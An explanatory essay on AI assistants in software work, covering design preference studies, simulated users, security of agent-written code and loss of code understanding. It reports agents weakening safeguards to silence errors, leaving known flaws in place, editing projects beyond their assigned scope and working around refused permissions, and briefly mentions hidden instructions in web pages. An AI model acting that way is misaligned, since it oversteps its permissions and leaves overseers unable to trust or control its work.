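Designers disagree about which design is better. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 professional designers to compare the same 600 pairs of AI-generated phone screens. Two designers picked the same screen only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They agreed most about forms (72%) and hardly at all about login screens. Some wanted calm screens with few options while others wanted more information, and some liked large photographs that others found distracting.

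GPT-5 predicted an individual designer's choices 57.7% of the time. Showing it eight of that designer's earlier choices on similar screens raised this to 58.9%. A smaller model trained on 360 of one designer's choices reached 60.2%, better than the same model trained on the choices of all 20 designers. So a model can learn some of a designer's taste. It can predict that designer's choices nearly as well as a colleague's choices do, but colleagues' choices are poor predictors. The designers also judged pictures of screens, and a screen that looks good may still be confusing to use.

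Newer models' judgments still differ from people's. In *DSArena* (2026), three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged pairs of data analyses and agreed with people's votes about 67% of the time. People gave more weight to visual clarity than the models did, and less to statistical justification. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) found that when people were divided over two charts, leading models tended to give nearly the same verdict every time, so a team relying on that verdict wouldn't learn that its readers were split.

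Professional designers also misjudge what users prefer. In *AlignUI* (2026), the sliders, text boxes and other controls that people preferred for editing images often differed both from those a model recommended and from those in Photoshop and Adobe Express, which designers had refined through user testing. This is a reason to ask users what they prefer, whether a person or a model made the design.

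### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model instructed to behave like a particular kind of person. Simulations are tempting because they are cheap. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran them on real shopping and banking websites for about $0.48 each.

*What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared users simulated by GPT-4.1 with 3,431 real people in 12 studies that companies had run for their own purposes. Each task showed people a picture of a screen and asked where they would click first. The simulated users' most popular choice matched the real people's in 71% of tasks, but the overall pattern of clicks differed significantly in 53%.

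The model usually put nearly all its clicks on one element, while real people spread theirs more widely and sometimes misread a label. Those mistakes are what a designer most needs to see. Detailed descriptions of the participants didn't make the simulation meaningfully more accurate, and neither did using GPT-5.2. (All three researchers work for UXtweak, a user-research company, so they have an interest in the result.)

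Simulated users are also too capable and too polite. The model in *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) completed tasks in mobile apps more often than people did and reported fewer navigation problems. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 models play customers dealing with the same AI customer-service agent. The simulated customers cooperated more and gave the agent better ratings. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, generally more capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people, so newer models may not fix this.

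Predicting whether a change will help is harder still. Companies usually find out with an A/B test, which shows two versions to randomly chosen groups of customers and compares what they do. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) simulated 67 past tests of marketing material at a large online shop, with 1,000 simulated customers in each.

The simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly 70% of the time. But always predicting an improvement would have been right 57% of the time, and the simulation tended to predict improvements. The real effects were also so small that repeating a test with real customers would have given the same direction only about 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero therefore don't treat the 70% as clear evidence that the simulation could distinguish good changes from bad ones.

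Vendors' accuracy figures deserve the same suspicion. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that in most published A/B tests the new version won, so a model that always picks the new version is right about 75–85% of the time, even though its answers don't help anyone choose between versions.

Simulations can overstate or understate the size of an effect. Hut and Masoero's simulation greatly exaggerated effects, while *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) found that a model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect on people in tests from the website Upworthy. In both studies, adjusting the model's answers to match data from real people greatly reduced the error. A company with years of such data may find simulations useful for deciding what to test, but a team launching its first product has no data for making that adjustment.

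### The assistant as a critic

Assistants are better at finding usability problems than at pretending to be customers. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) had GPT-4 check two apps against ten well-known usability principles. It found 73% and 77% of the known problems, compared with 57% and 63% for five experienced human evaluators combined. It was worse at noticing problems that involved several screens, such as a button whose name changes from one screen to the next.

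Finding problems doesn't guarantee a much better product. In *UXBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models explored working web pages and wrote critiques, and a coding agent then repaired the pages. The average score, given by another model, rose only from 3.27 to between 3.41 and 3.49. On the shopping and banking sites, an AI judge rated just under half of the recommendations from Chowdhury and colleagues' simulations as useful, but the researchers didn't measure whether following them helped real customers.

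### From intended user to real users

Before asking the assistant for anything, the engineer can write down who the product is for and what it will refuse to do:

> We're building this for people who cook from their phones on weeknights and can't find a recipe they liked last week. We won't show public counts, add folders, or ask for an account before the first save. By default, saved recipes are private and sorted newest first.

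Written decisions about what the product won't do matter most. An assistant asked to improve a list of saved recipes may well suggest folders, tags and sharing. Each is reasonable by itself, and the team would have to argue about each one again if it hadn't written down that it won't add them.

The engineer can then ask for variants of one small thing at a time, such as six wordings of an error message. After choosing one, they write down why, as *Taste Is Not a Moat* suggests, and keep the reasons where the assistant can read them. Next, they ask the assistant where a first-time reader would get stuck and which of the refusals the design breaks. As in a design review, each objection should name a screen and an action so that the engineer can try it.

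Then the team watches real people. It asks them to save a recipe and find it again, and doesn't help them. Sharma, Phatak and Petrosyan (2026) give the usual formula for how many people to watch:

*share of problems found = 1 − (1 − L)ⁿ,*

where *n* is the number of people and *L* is the share of the problems that one person reveals. If *L* is 30%, five people reveal about 83% of the problems. If it is only 10%, they reveal about 41%, so it is better to watch five people, fix what they struggled with and watch five more. Five people are enough to find many problems but far too few to show which of several prototypes is best.

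Suppose three of the five people press "save" in a kitchen with poor reception, see "Request failed" and give up. The assistant suggests "You're offline. We'll save this recipe when you reconnect." That message is much better, but it is true only if the site does save the recipe later. The team has to decide whether to build that, so choosing the wording is partly a decision about what the product should do.

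A team has probably stopped making these decisions when it describes its intended user as "everyone", can't name a feature it has recently refused, or explains a default by saying that the agent chose it. It is also a bad sign if the team has added features for a month and nobody on it has watched a customer use the product in that time.

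## Keeping the software secure

The recipe team has decided that saved recipes are private by default, but the code has to enforce that. Suppose an agent builds a page that shows readers their saved recipes, newest first, and the page passes every test. The server sends whichever list is requested without checking that it belongs to the person requesting it, so one reader could get another's. That could do harm, because a list of recipes can suggest that somebody is pregnant or has diabetes.

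Ordinary tests miss this flaw because they check that the software does what people asked for. Secure software also has to block actions that nobody thought to mention, and there are far more of those. If 60,000 readers each have one list of saved recipes, the server should allow 60,000 pairings of a reader with a list and refuse about 3.6 billion. Most readers never try a forbidden pairing, so nobody reports the flaw either.

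Nobody can test all 3.6 billion pairings of readers and lists, but the rule that readers may open only their own lists covers every one. Once somebody has written that rule down, an agent can enforce it, and a test can confirm that the server refuses to show one reader another's list. Much of security can therefore be checked, but only after somebody has chosen the rules.

### How often working code is also secure

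In a 2021 study by Pearce and colleagues, about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions were vulnerable on tasks where security mattered, according to *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Copilot only completed code at the time, so a developer might have caught the mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested six agents that carried out the whole task, and published the results in October.

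One study started from 150 flaws in real software. For each flaw, the researchers removed the code that had contained it and asked an agent to write that code again from a description of what the software should do. The descriptions never mentioned security. Each flaw was used for three tasks, in which the agent had to replace a function, whole files or a larger part of the project, making 450 tasks in all. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether an attack on the original flaw still succeeded.

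The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but it was also secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the best result. GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked in 89.1% of tasks and was also secure in 24.7%, so nearly three in four of the programs someone accepted because they worked would have been vulnerable.

The results depended heavily on the kind of flaw. The table gives averages for the six agents.

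| Kind of flaw | What secure code has to do | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Stay within the memory set aside for it | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | Keep files inside the intended folder | 24.3% |
| Injection | Stop a user's text from running as a command | 23.9% |
| Access control | Check who may do what | 18.3% |
| Server-side requests | Refuse to contact forbidden addresses | 2.4% |
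| Information exposure | Leave out data the recipient shouldn't see | 0.7% |

The last two rows cover only 7 and 8 of the 150 flaws, but the pattern makes sense. Careful programmers routinely check memory limits, but they can't work out which data a company wants to withhold just by being careful. In Calçado's example, an agent that hasn't found the team's safer function writes a plain web request, which can lead to the kind of flaw in the second-to-last row.

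Extra effort on ordinary testing doesn't make code much more secure. In one task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks, found and fixed a fault, and passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the feature worked. But it failed all four security tests because it read the files with a function that isn't safe for untrusted input. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version from the same library.

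These figures don't mean that three quarters of AI-written code is insecure, because every task came from a place where developers had already made a mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured flaws that were complicated to repair. They also didn't test how often human programmers would repeat the mistakes. Some agents seem to have reproduced the original flawed code from memory.

A different set of tasks gave a much better result. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code running Sonnet 5.5 attempted 48 tasks five times each, and 86.7% of the attempts produced code that worked and was secure. The choice of tasks probably explains most of the gap between this figure and the 25%. Both figures show that some working code is insecure, but neither is a good estimate for a team's own code.

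### Two failures and the decisions nobody made

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and chat, became popular in early 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, said he "didn't write one line of code" for the site, according to SecurityBrief UK. The security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. The exposed data included private messages, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million keys that give software access to accounts, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*.

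Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a database hosting service. In many Supabase apps, the visitor's browser contacts the database directly, using a key that is public by design. This is safe only if the database has rules, known as row-level security, that limit which records each visitor can read or change. Moltbook hadn't switched them on. The site worked without them, so it could run without anyone deciding who should be able to read private messages. Moltbook secured the database after Wiz reported the problem.

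The second case involves Lovable, a service that builds apps from written descriptions. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reproduces the public record of a flaw in sites built with Lovable up to April 2025. The sites' database rules were too weak, so outsiders could read or change the data. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 in that record.

Apps built with AI can still expose personal data. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) describes an analysis by the security company Crissy Field of 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase. The first page of 24,664 projects sent database records to visitors who hadn't logged in, and in 7,403 of those projects the records included email addresses. Crissy Field also found more than 1,000 records with passport numbers.

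The thousand passport numbers were surely not meant to be public, but many of the other records probably were, like the products in an online shop. Some of the email addresses were public contacts or test data. The projects also weren't a representative sample, and Crissy Field has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells security reviews.

Lovable disputes the 2025 record because its customers accept responsibility for protecting their apps' data. It has a point, since it can't know whether a list of names is a public team page or a list of patients. But somebody had to decide who could see each kind of data, and Lovable left that to its customers. Many of them use the service because they can't program, and they may not know that there is a decision to make. Some apparently assumed that the app had taken care of it.

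A safe default can protect people who don't know there is a decision to make. Lovable now checks for missing access rules when a customer publishes an app, and Supabase has tightened its settings for new projects, although existing tables keep their old permissions. Unsafe defaults can do harm. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that some app-building tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. The security company Red Access found that about 5,000 apps and other items made with such tools exposed sensitive corporate data.

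*Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company UpGuard could read 16,326 Supabase databases without logging in. More than half contained personal data, and UpGuard blames apps designed by coding agents. But this count can't show that agents are worse than people at setting access rules, because people were forgetting those rules long before agents existed, and nobody knows how many of these databases people would have left open.

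### Why AI-built apps have these flaws

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined 200 public web apps in which agents had written at least 90% of the code. The study found 1,186 vulnerabilities, with at least one in 91% of the apps. The most common kind, a missing or incomplete check on who is allowed to perform an action, affected 64% of the apps. The study did not compare these apps with apps written by people.

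Deng and colleagues also read the code and its history to work out how each flaw arose. More than half (55.5%) broke a rule the user had never stated, such as the need to check permissions on the server. Another 14.7% came from shortcuts that made sense only in a demonstration. In 8.4%, the agent had weakened a safeguard to make an error go away.

Some flaws arose because agents lost track of earlier work. One agent added a check to a new group of functions but left 11 older ones unprotected. Another wrote a note to add password checking later, and the app went online without it. Unfinished work like this caused only 50 of the flaws, but 90% of those were high or critical in severity.

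### Asking for secure code

The simplest remedy is to mention security in the request. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests with one extra sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 percentage points each, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only 1. The sentence hardly helped with information exposure or server-side requests, probably because it doesn't specify which data or addresses are off limits.

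There is less to gain where results are already good. With Sonnet 5.5, a similar instruction raised the share of secure attempts from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that worked fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that were both secure and working barely changed.

Deng and colleagues tested several remedies on 70 of the flaws they had found. They restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared and had an agent do the same job three times under each condition. Each of the other conditions in the table changed one thing about the first.

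| Condition | How often the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a short, non-expert request | 25.7% |
| The request says the code must be ready for production | 11.0% |
| The agent loads a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| The request tells the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
| A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
| The request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

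With 210 runs per condition, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance, but the larger ones are probably real. The last row is surprising because engineers usually get better results from detailed requests. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed the details more literally and used less of its own judgement. An engineer who specifies how to build a feature should therefore specify its access rules too.

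In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw came back, the agent had identified the risk but left the flaw in, often adding a comment or warning. Teams can catch some of these flaws by reading the agent's warnings and treating each one as unfinished work.

### Finding and repairing flaws

An agent that leaves out a rule while building a feature may still find the omission when asked to look for flaws. Deng and colleagues used Claude Code and GitHub Copilot as auditors, although Claude Code had also built many of the apps. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both well behind the best available in December 2026.

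Each agent examined every app twice, with different security instructions each time. The audits produced 11,150 reports. Deng and colleagues merged duplicates and removed flaws that AI hadn't introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then traced whether an outsider's input could reach each suspected flaw, and tried a harmless test where possible. Two human reviewers confirmed 1,186 of the 1,287 candidates that remained.

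Checking eliminated about 44% of the distinct candidates. The checking agent made most of the rejections, and people rejected only 8% of what it passed on. This is much better than asking engineers to read 11,150 reports, but a checking agent can also dismiss real flaws, so a team should review a sample of its rejections.

The auditors seem to have missed little. They found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice app. Two security researchers also examined 20 of the real apps independently and found nothing new. If a method misses nothing in *n* cases, its true miss rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, so the auditors' miss rate for real apps is probably below 15%.

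Auditing 200 apps took 128 hours of computing, or about 39 minutes per app. Even a small team could run such an audit before each major release, though people would still have to confirm the results.

Agents can also find flaws in professionally maintained software. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8* describes one that Claude found in Supabase's code. A feature for working with data through an AI assistant relied on the browser to identify which organisation a project belonged to, and used the answer to decide how much data the assistant could use. Claude's report, which Anthropic's security team assessed, recommends looking up the organisation on the server instead. Supabase has since fixed the flaw. The case shows that companies with security experts make the same kind of mistake, though we can't tell from one success how many false alarms came before it.

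Using more than one model helps. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the best agent wrote secure, working code for 25.1% of tasks, while at least one of the six did so for 44% and none did for the other 56%. These tests measured how well the agents write code, and models may share more blind spots when reviewing it than the results suggest.

When an agent repairs a flaw, the team needs evidence that the flaw is gone and that the feature still works. The team can check its tests with Wu and colleagues' method, which requires the functional tests to pass both before and after the repair, and the security test to fail before it and pass after it. If the security test already passes on the flawed code, a pass after the repair isn't evidence that the flaw is gone.

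The test should also run the code and check its behaviour instead of searching the code for particular words. Wu and colleagues rewrote the tests for many of their tasks because a program could sometimes pass the originals just by including certain comments.

### Drafting a threat model

An audit looks for flaws in existing code. A threat model, preferably made earlier, lists what could go wrong, who could cause it and what the team will do about it. To make one, engineers look at each trust boundary, a place where data or requests pass between people or programs that the team trusts to different degrees. One example is the boundary between a reader's browser and the recipe site's server.

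Naming the threats seems to help agents too. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) gives results for 392 tasks of building the server side of an app. When the prompt didn't mention security, 56.1% of the programs worked and were secure. A general reminder raised this to 66.1%, and instructions about the exact weaknesses in each task raised it to 68.6%.

The specific instructions made the programs less likely to work at all, which is partly why they look barely better than the general reminder. Among the programs that worked, 65% were secure without a reminder, 78% with the general reminder and 85% with the specific instructions. A threat model would probably help less than the specific instructions did, because no real team knows every weakness in advance.

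An assistant can write a first draft quickly. The engineer describes the parts of the system, the data it holds and the people who use it, then asks what unwanted actions someone could take at each boundary, how much harm each would cause and how to test for it. Part of the result for the recipe website might look like this:

| Threat | Rule the team chooses | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A reader opens another reader's saved recipes | Only the owner may open a list | The server refuses a second test reader |
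| A support worker browses lists out of curiosity | Staff may open a list only while handling that reader's request | The server refuses a staff account with no open request |
| The weekly email goes to a stranger because of a typing mistake | The site sends nothing until the reader confirms the address | An unconfirmed test address receives no recipes |
| A coding agent deletes real accounts while testing | Agents work only with invented data | The agent's account can't connect to the real database |

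The assistant can suggest the threats and write the tests, but the middle column contains business decisions. For example, the rule for support workers will slow some requests, and the company has to decide whether the privacy is worth the delay. The assistant may also lack relevant information, such as the fact that a former employee still has a shared password.

### Limits on the agent itself

A coding agent can often read the same files and run the same commands as the engineer who started it, including files that contain passwords. Many agents ask before taking certain actions, but this works only if the engineer pays attention.

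In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents for software work and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true figures may be worse, since these are self-reported and people may not want to admit to being careless.

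People pay more attention when the stakes are obvious. About three quarters checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Most would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full control of the computer (56.1%).

Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to let an agent read files than to grant it other permissions. But an agent that reads a file of passwords may send them to the company that runs the model, even though reading changes nothing in the file. Permission to read a whole folder can therefore conflict with a rule about sensitive data.

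An agent can also do something the engineer didn't want while staying within its permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on another way. It may have found a legitimate alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell. A refusal should therefore include the reason, such as "don't do anything that needs the customer database".

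In an experiment by Yan, cited by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that people wrote beforehand stopped fewer unwanted actions than approving each action or having a model review it. People had set most of their rules to "ask me", and when the agent asked, they approved most of the unwanted actions.

It is safer to limit what the agent can reach, so that less depends on anyone's attention. The agent can work in an isolated environment with a copy of the code, invented data and temporary keys that give no access to anything important. It can run most commands there without asking permission, so the engineer gets fewer requests and is more likely to read them. A log of the agent's actions, which 57.9% of respondents wanted, lets the engineer check afterwards what it did.

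Packages are ready-made code published by other people. New ones need particular care because installing a package can run its code with the agent's permissions. Models sometimes generate plausible names for packages that don't exist, and an attacker could publish harmful code under such a name. Before an agent installs a new package, a person should confirm that it exists, that it is the one the official documentation recommends and that the project needs it.

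Invented code usually fails straight away, but not always. In one app that Deng and colleagues examined, an agent had written a call to an encryption function that doesn't exist. The surrounding code handled the error, so the app kept running and stored its secrets without effective encryption.

Agents also read text written by strangers, such as web pages and bug reports, and may follow instructions hidden in it. Salerno and colleagues describe a proposal by Kravchenko and colleagues to process such text separately and pass only checked results to the main agent. A simpler precaution is to avoid giving one agent untrusted text, valuable secrets and a way to send data out all at the same time.

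### An order of work

Engineers can start by listing what an attacker might want and where requests cross a trust boundary. The recipe site's list should include email addresses, saved recipes, payment records, the keys to its database and any coding agent with access to these. An assistant can search the code for forgotten data, such as old backups. In one of the apps that Deng and colleagues studied, someone had published database backups along with the code.

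People on the team then decide who may read and change each kind of data. Nobody has access by default, and someone has to be responsible for each decision to grant or refuse it. The team can also decide not to keep some data. If the recipe site has no use for readers' birth dates, deleting them is safer than storing and protecting them.

Next, an agent turns the decisions into automatic checks that run on every change. Each access rule needs at least one test where the server allows a request and one where it refuses. Other checks can reject exposed passwords, packages with known vulnerabilities and database tables without access rules. Before a release, the agent can also search for notes such as "add later" or "for demo". This search would have caught some of the worst flaws in Deng and colleagues' study. As with the architecture rules, only a person should be able to relax these checks.

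A platform's built-in security tools help, but their names can be misleading. According to KIberblick, Lovable runs its "quick scan" automatically when a customer publishes an app, but the customer has to start the more thorough "deep scan". Lovable warns that neither guarantees security.

Finally, someone who didn't build the system reviews it. A different AI model can do a first review, using the threat model. A person with security experience should then check the parts that handle logins, payments and personal data, where a missed fault could cost far more than the review. Crissy Field recommends doing this before any customer data enters the app and again after major changes.

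The team should also agree on who will respond if the review comes too late. Under European law, a company that discovers outsiders could read personal data may have 72 hours to report it, which leaves little time to decide who is in charge.

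## Staying able to understand and change the code

Engineers have to understand what code does before they can fix a failure in it. Suppose an agent wrote the program that sends a recipe website's weekly email, and the program skips any reader whose list includes a deleted recipe. The code is tidy and passes its tests, but nobody on the team knows that it skips anyone. When a cook deletes a popular recipe, 9,000 readers stop getting the email, and the engineers spend an afternoon looking for a fault at the email company.

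### What cognitive debt means

Cognitive debt covers only the understanding that people need for their work but lack. The recipe team doesn't know how the email company's servers work, but that isn't cognitive debt, because the team will never have to repair them. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, uses the term in much the same way.

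The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that a program's developers have a theory of how it works that the code doesn't fully contain. In 1992 Ward Cunningham compared releasing immature code to going into debt, because it saves time at first but can slow down later work. In 2025 Kosmyna and colleagues used the term "cognitive debt" for the weaker mental engagement they measured in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT.

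Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, applies the term "cognitive debt" to a whole team's understanding of its system. She describes a student team that built software quickly until the eighth week of a course, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, uses "comprehension debt" for much the same problem.

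It is easy to confuse cognitive debt with other problems that need different remedies.

| Problem | Example from the recipe website | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Poor code, or technical debt | Four features each count the likes separately, and everyone knows it | Reorganising the code |
| Cognitive debt | Nobody knows that the email program skips some readers | Reading the program and explaining it to colleagues |
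| Missing reasons, which Storey calls intent debt | No record shows whether anyone wanted to skip those readers | Asking whoever decided, and writing down the answer |
| Lost general skill | An engineer can no longer find a fault in any program without an assistant | Practice |

Even an excellent engineer knows nothing about the email program when they first join the team. Messy code is also harder to understand, and people who don't understand code tend to make it messier.

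Developers were copying code they didn't understand long before AI, but writing a program by hand forces them to understand at least part of it. An agent removes the need to write it by hand, and produces code faster than anyone can read it.

### An experiment with a board game

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) measured how much understanding people lose this way. The study randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two assistants, both running GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. One was an agent that edited the students' code. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the code and offered only general examples of up to five lines, so the students had to write most of the code themselves.

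The students had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of noughts and crosses on a 5 × 5 board, with two symbols per turn. Nobody told them that they would then have to answer 12 questions about their code and extend it. Another model wrote the questions to fit each student's program, and the researchers checked them and found few errors.

The agent users finished the game faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on questions about how well they understood their own code (Cohen's d above 0.80, p < 0.002). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average agent user scored lower than about 79% of the chatbot users. The groups were small, so a d of 0.80 has a wide 95% interval, roughly 0.25 to 1.35.

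| Question about the student's own code | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent passages is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this passage for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this passage changed? | 74% | 75% |

When asked which of two passages of code was theirs, the agent users did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. That may not matter much, because an engineer can look up the exact wording. It is more worrying that they often didn't know what a passage was for.

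However, the two groups were equally good at predicting the effect of a change, which is probably the closest of the four to real maintenance. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the game behaved without knowing its code.

Students who did better on an earlier web programming quiz also understood their code better, whichever assistant they used. But among the agent users, students with higher quiz scores didn't build better games, so a teacher or manager who saw only the finished games couldn't have told which students understood their code.

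Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to extend their own game with only the chatbot to help. They had to colour the symbols, add a reset button and let players win by taking all four corners. The agent users scored about 4 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so the true difference could favour either group.

This near-tie may result from two large, opposing effects. The agent users understood less, but they started with better code because they had completed more of the first task. Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each effect.

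| Difference between agent and chatbot users | Effect on the extension score |
|---|---|
| Better code to start from | +17.7 points |
| Weaker understanding | −20.4 points |
| Everything else | +6.5 points |
| **Total** | **+3.8 points** |

Controlling for first-task accuracy means comparing agent users with chatbot users who did equally well on the original game. This removes the advantage agent users had from better starting code and leaves them about 14 points behind (6.5 − 20.4).

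Participants were randomly assigned to have the agent or not, but how well they understood the code wasn't randomized, so this breakdown is less reliable than the total. Engineers also keep the better code an agent gives them. For one small extension, the agent users seem to have lost nothing overall. The overall effect might be worse over many changes, because the head start comes only once but the engineer has to understand the code for each change.

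### Searching for planted faults

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), published in November, describes an experiment with 35 participants, including students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java by hand, wrote another with a chat assistant and, for a third, read only the description. The tasks were to remove a line break from some text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate an invoice.

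The experimenter then planted four faults in each piece of code the participants had produced, for example by changing a plus to a minus. A ready-made solution to the third task contained five faults. The participants, who hadn't expected this, had to find the faults just by reading the code.

| | Written by hand | Written with the assistant | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
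| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Participants found 11% more faults in code they had written themselves than in the assistant's code (a difference of 8.5 percentage points), and they searched their own code 20% faster. They still knew the assistant's code much better than code they had never seen, so they must have learned something about it from prompting and checking.

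After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Oertel and colleagues estimate that participants needed 21.7% less time per fault in their own code (p = 0.043). The size of the difference is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 38%.

Some of the advantage was just memory. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own work, compared with 34% in the assisted work. Six months later they would have forgotten much of both, and the gap might be smaller. But the programs were tiny, and some participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the task.

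The assistant saved about ten minutes of programming per task, while each search took only 30 seconds longer. An engineer could search the code 20 times before using up the time saved. But they would miss about one more fault in every three searches, and a single missed fault can easily take more than ten minutes to deal with.

The assistant ran on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model far weaker than the models of late 2026. A stronger model needs fewer corrections, so people might learn even less about its code. But its code might be closer to what people expect, and so easier to understand. Oertel and colleagues mention both possibilities, and neither experiment can show which is right.

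Experiments on existing code have found less harm to understanding. In a 15-person experiment by Qiao, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025), *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming*, GitHub Copilot helped participants complete more of their work but didn't improve their understanding of the code, according to Oertel and colleagues. In another, by Alakmeh and colleagues, 21 people understood code about equally well with and without AI. Both experiments were small enough to have missed a real difference. People may also have less understanding to lose when somebody else wrote most of the code.

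### Losing track of a real project

An experiment that lasts an hour or two can't show how understanding fades over months. In *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI*, Maganti describes losing track of the SQLite tools' code several times. Maganti still knew the overall architecture, but not where things were or which functions called which. When an unexpected fault appeared, Maganti had no idea what was causing it.

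Losing track of the code also made the agent harder to direct. Maganti had to describe what the part that needed to change did, instead of naming it, and the agent sometimes chose the wrong part. This is a problem for anyone who plans to leave understanding the code to the agent, because they need some understanding of it themselves to tell the agent what to do.

An October survey suggests that many companies have a similar problem, but its sponsor has an interest in the result. Undo, which sells debugging tools, paid the research firm Coleman Parkes to run it, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). The respondents were 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. Stokel-Walker reports in *AI code causes real world production outages* (2026) that 35% of these companies' AI-generated code goes into use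 before their teams fully understand it. Their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code.

Leaders can only guess how well their engineers understand the code. Teams don't always fully understand handwritten code either, and without the same figures for it, it is hard to know how much of the problem is new. The companies all build critical software on complex code, so their engineers would probably spend a lot of time debugging even without AI assistants.

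### Whether somebody has to read the code

Ewerlöf ties responsibility for software to understanding it, and says AI can't take over that responsibility because it can't suffer consequences. He thinks how closely engineers study a piece of code should depend on how much harm a failure could do, how far it could spread and how soon somebody would notice.

By this standard, nobody needs to read the code of a small program for personal use, or of a throwaway script whose results are easy to check. Engineers do need to read the code of software for hospitals or banks. They also need to read some of the recipe website's code, because although a crooked button is obvious and harmless, a fault that charges customers twice is harmful and not obvious.

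Others, like Paxton, doubt that every line is worth reading, and some would rather put the effort into testing. One engineer in Tavantzis and colleagues' review sees no need to trust a model's output when a team can check it against a specification. Tests run after every change, while people skim some changes.

Oertel and colleagues' results give this side some support, because they show that reading code doesn't reliably catch every mistake. Their participants knew that the code contained faults, had a description of what it should do and were looking at only a few lines, but they still missed a third of the faults in code they hadn't seen before.

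But nobody can test everything either. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Somebody has to choose what to test, and nobody on the recipe team thought to test deleted recipes. Anyone who read the email program would have seen a line that skips readers and could have asked whether the team wanted that.

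Russo leaves the coding to agents and usually has five to ten sessions open, but still reads each change when an agent proposes it. Before the agent starts, Russo also works out with it how to split the work into changes small enough to digest. This is a good compromise, although it may not preserve as much understanding as writing the code. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, even students who accepted an agent's edits one file at a time scored below the average chatbot user.

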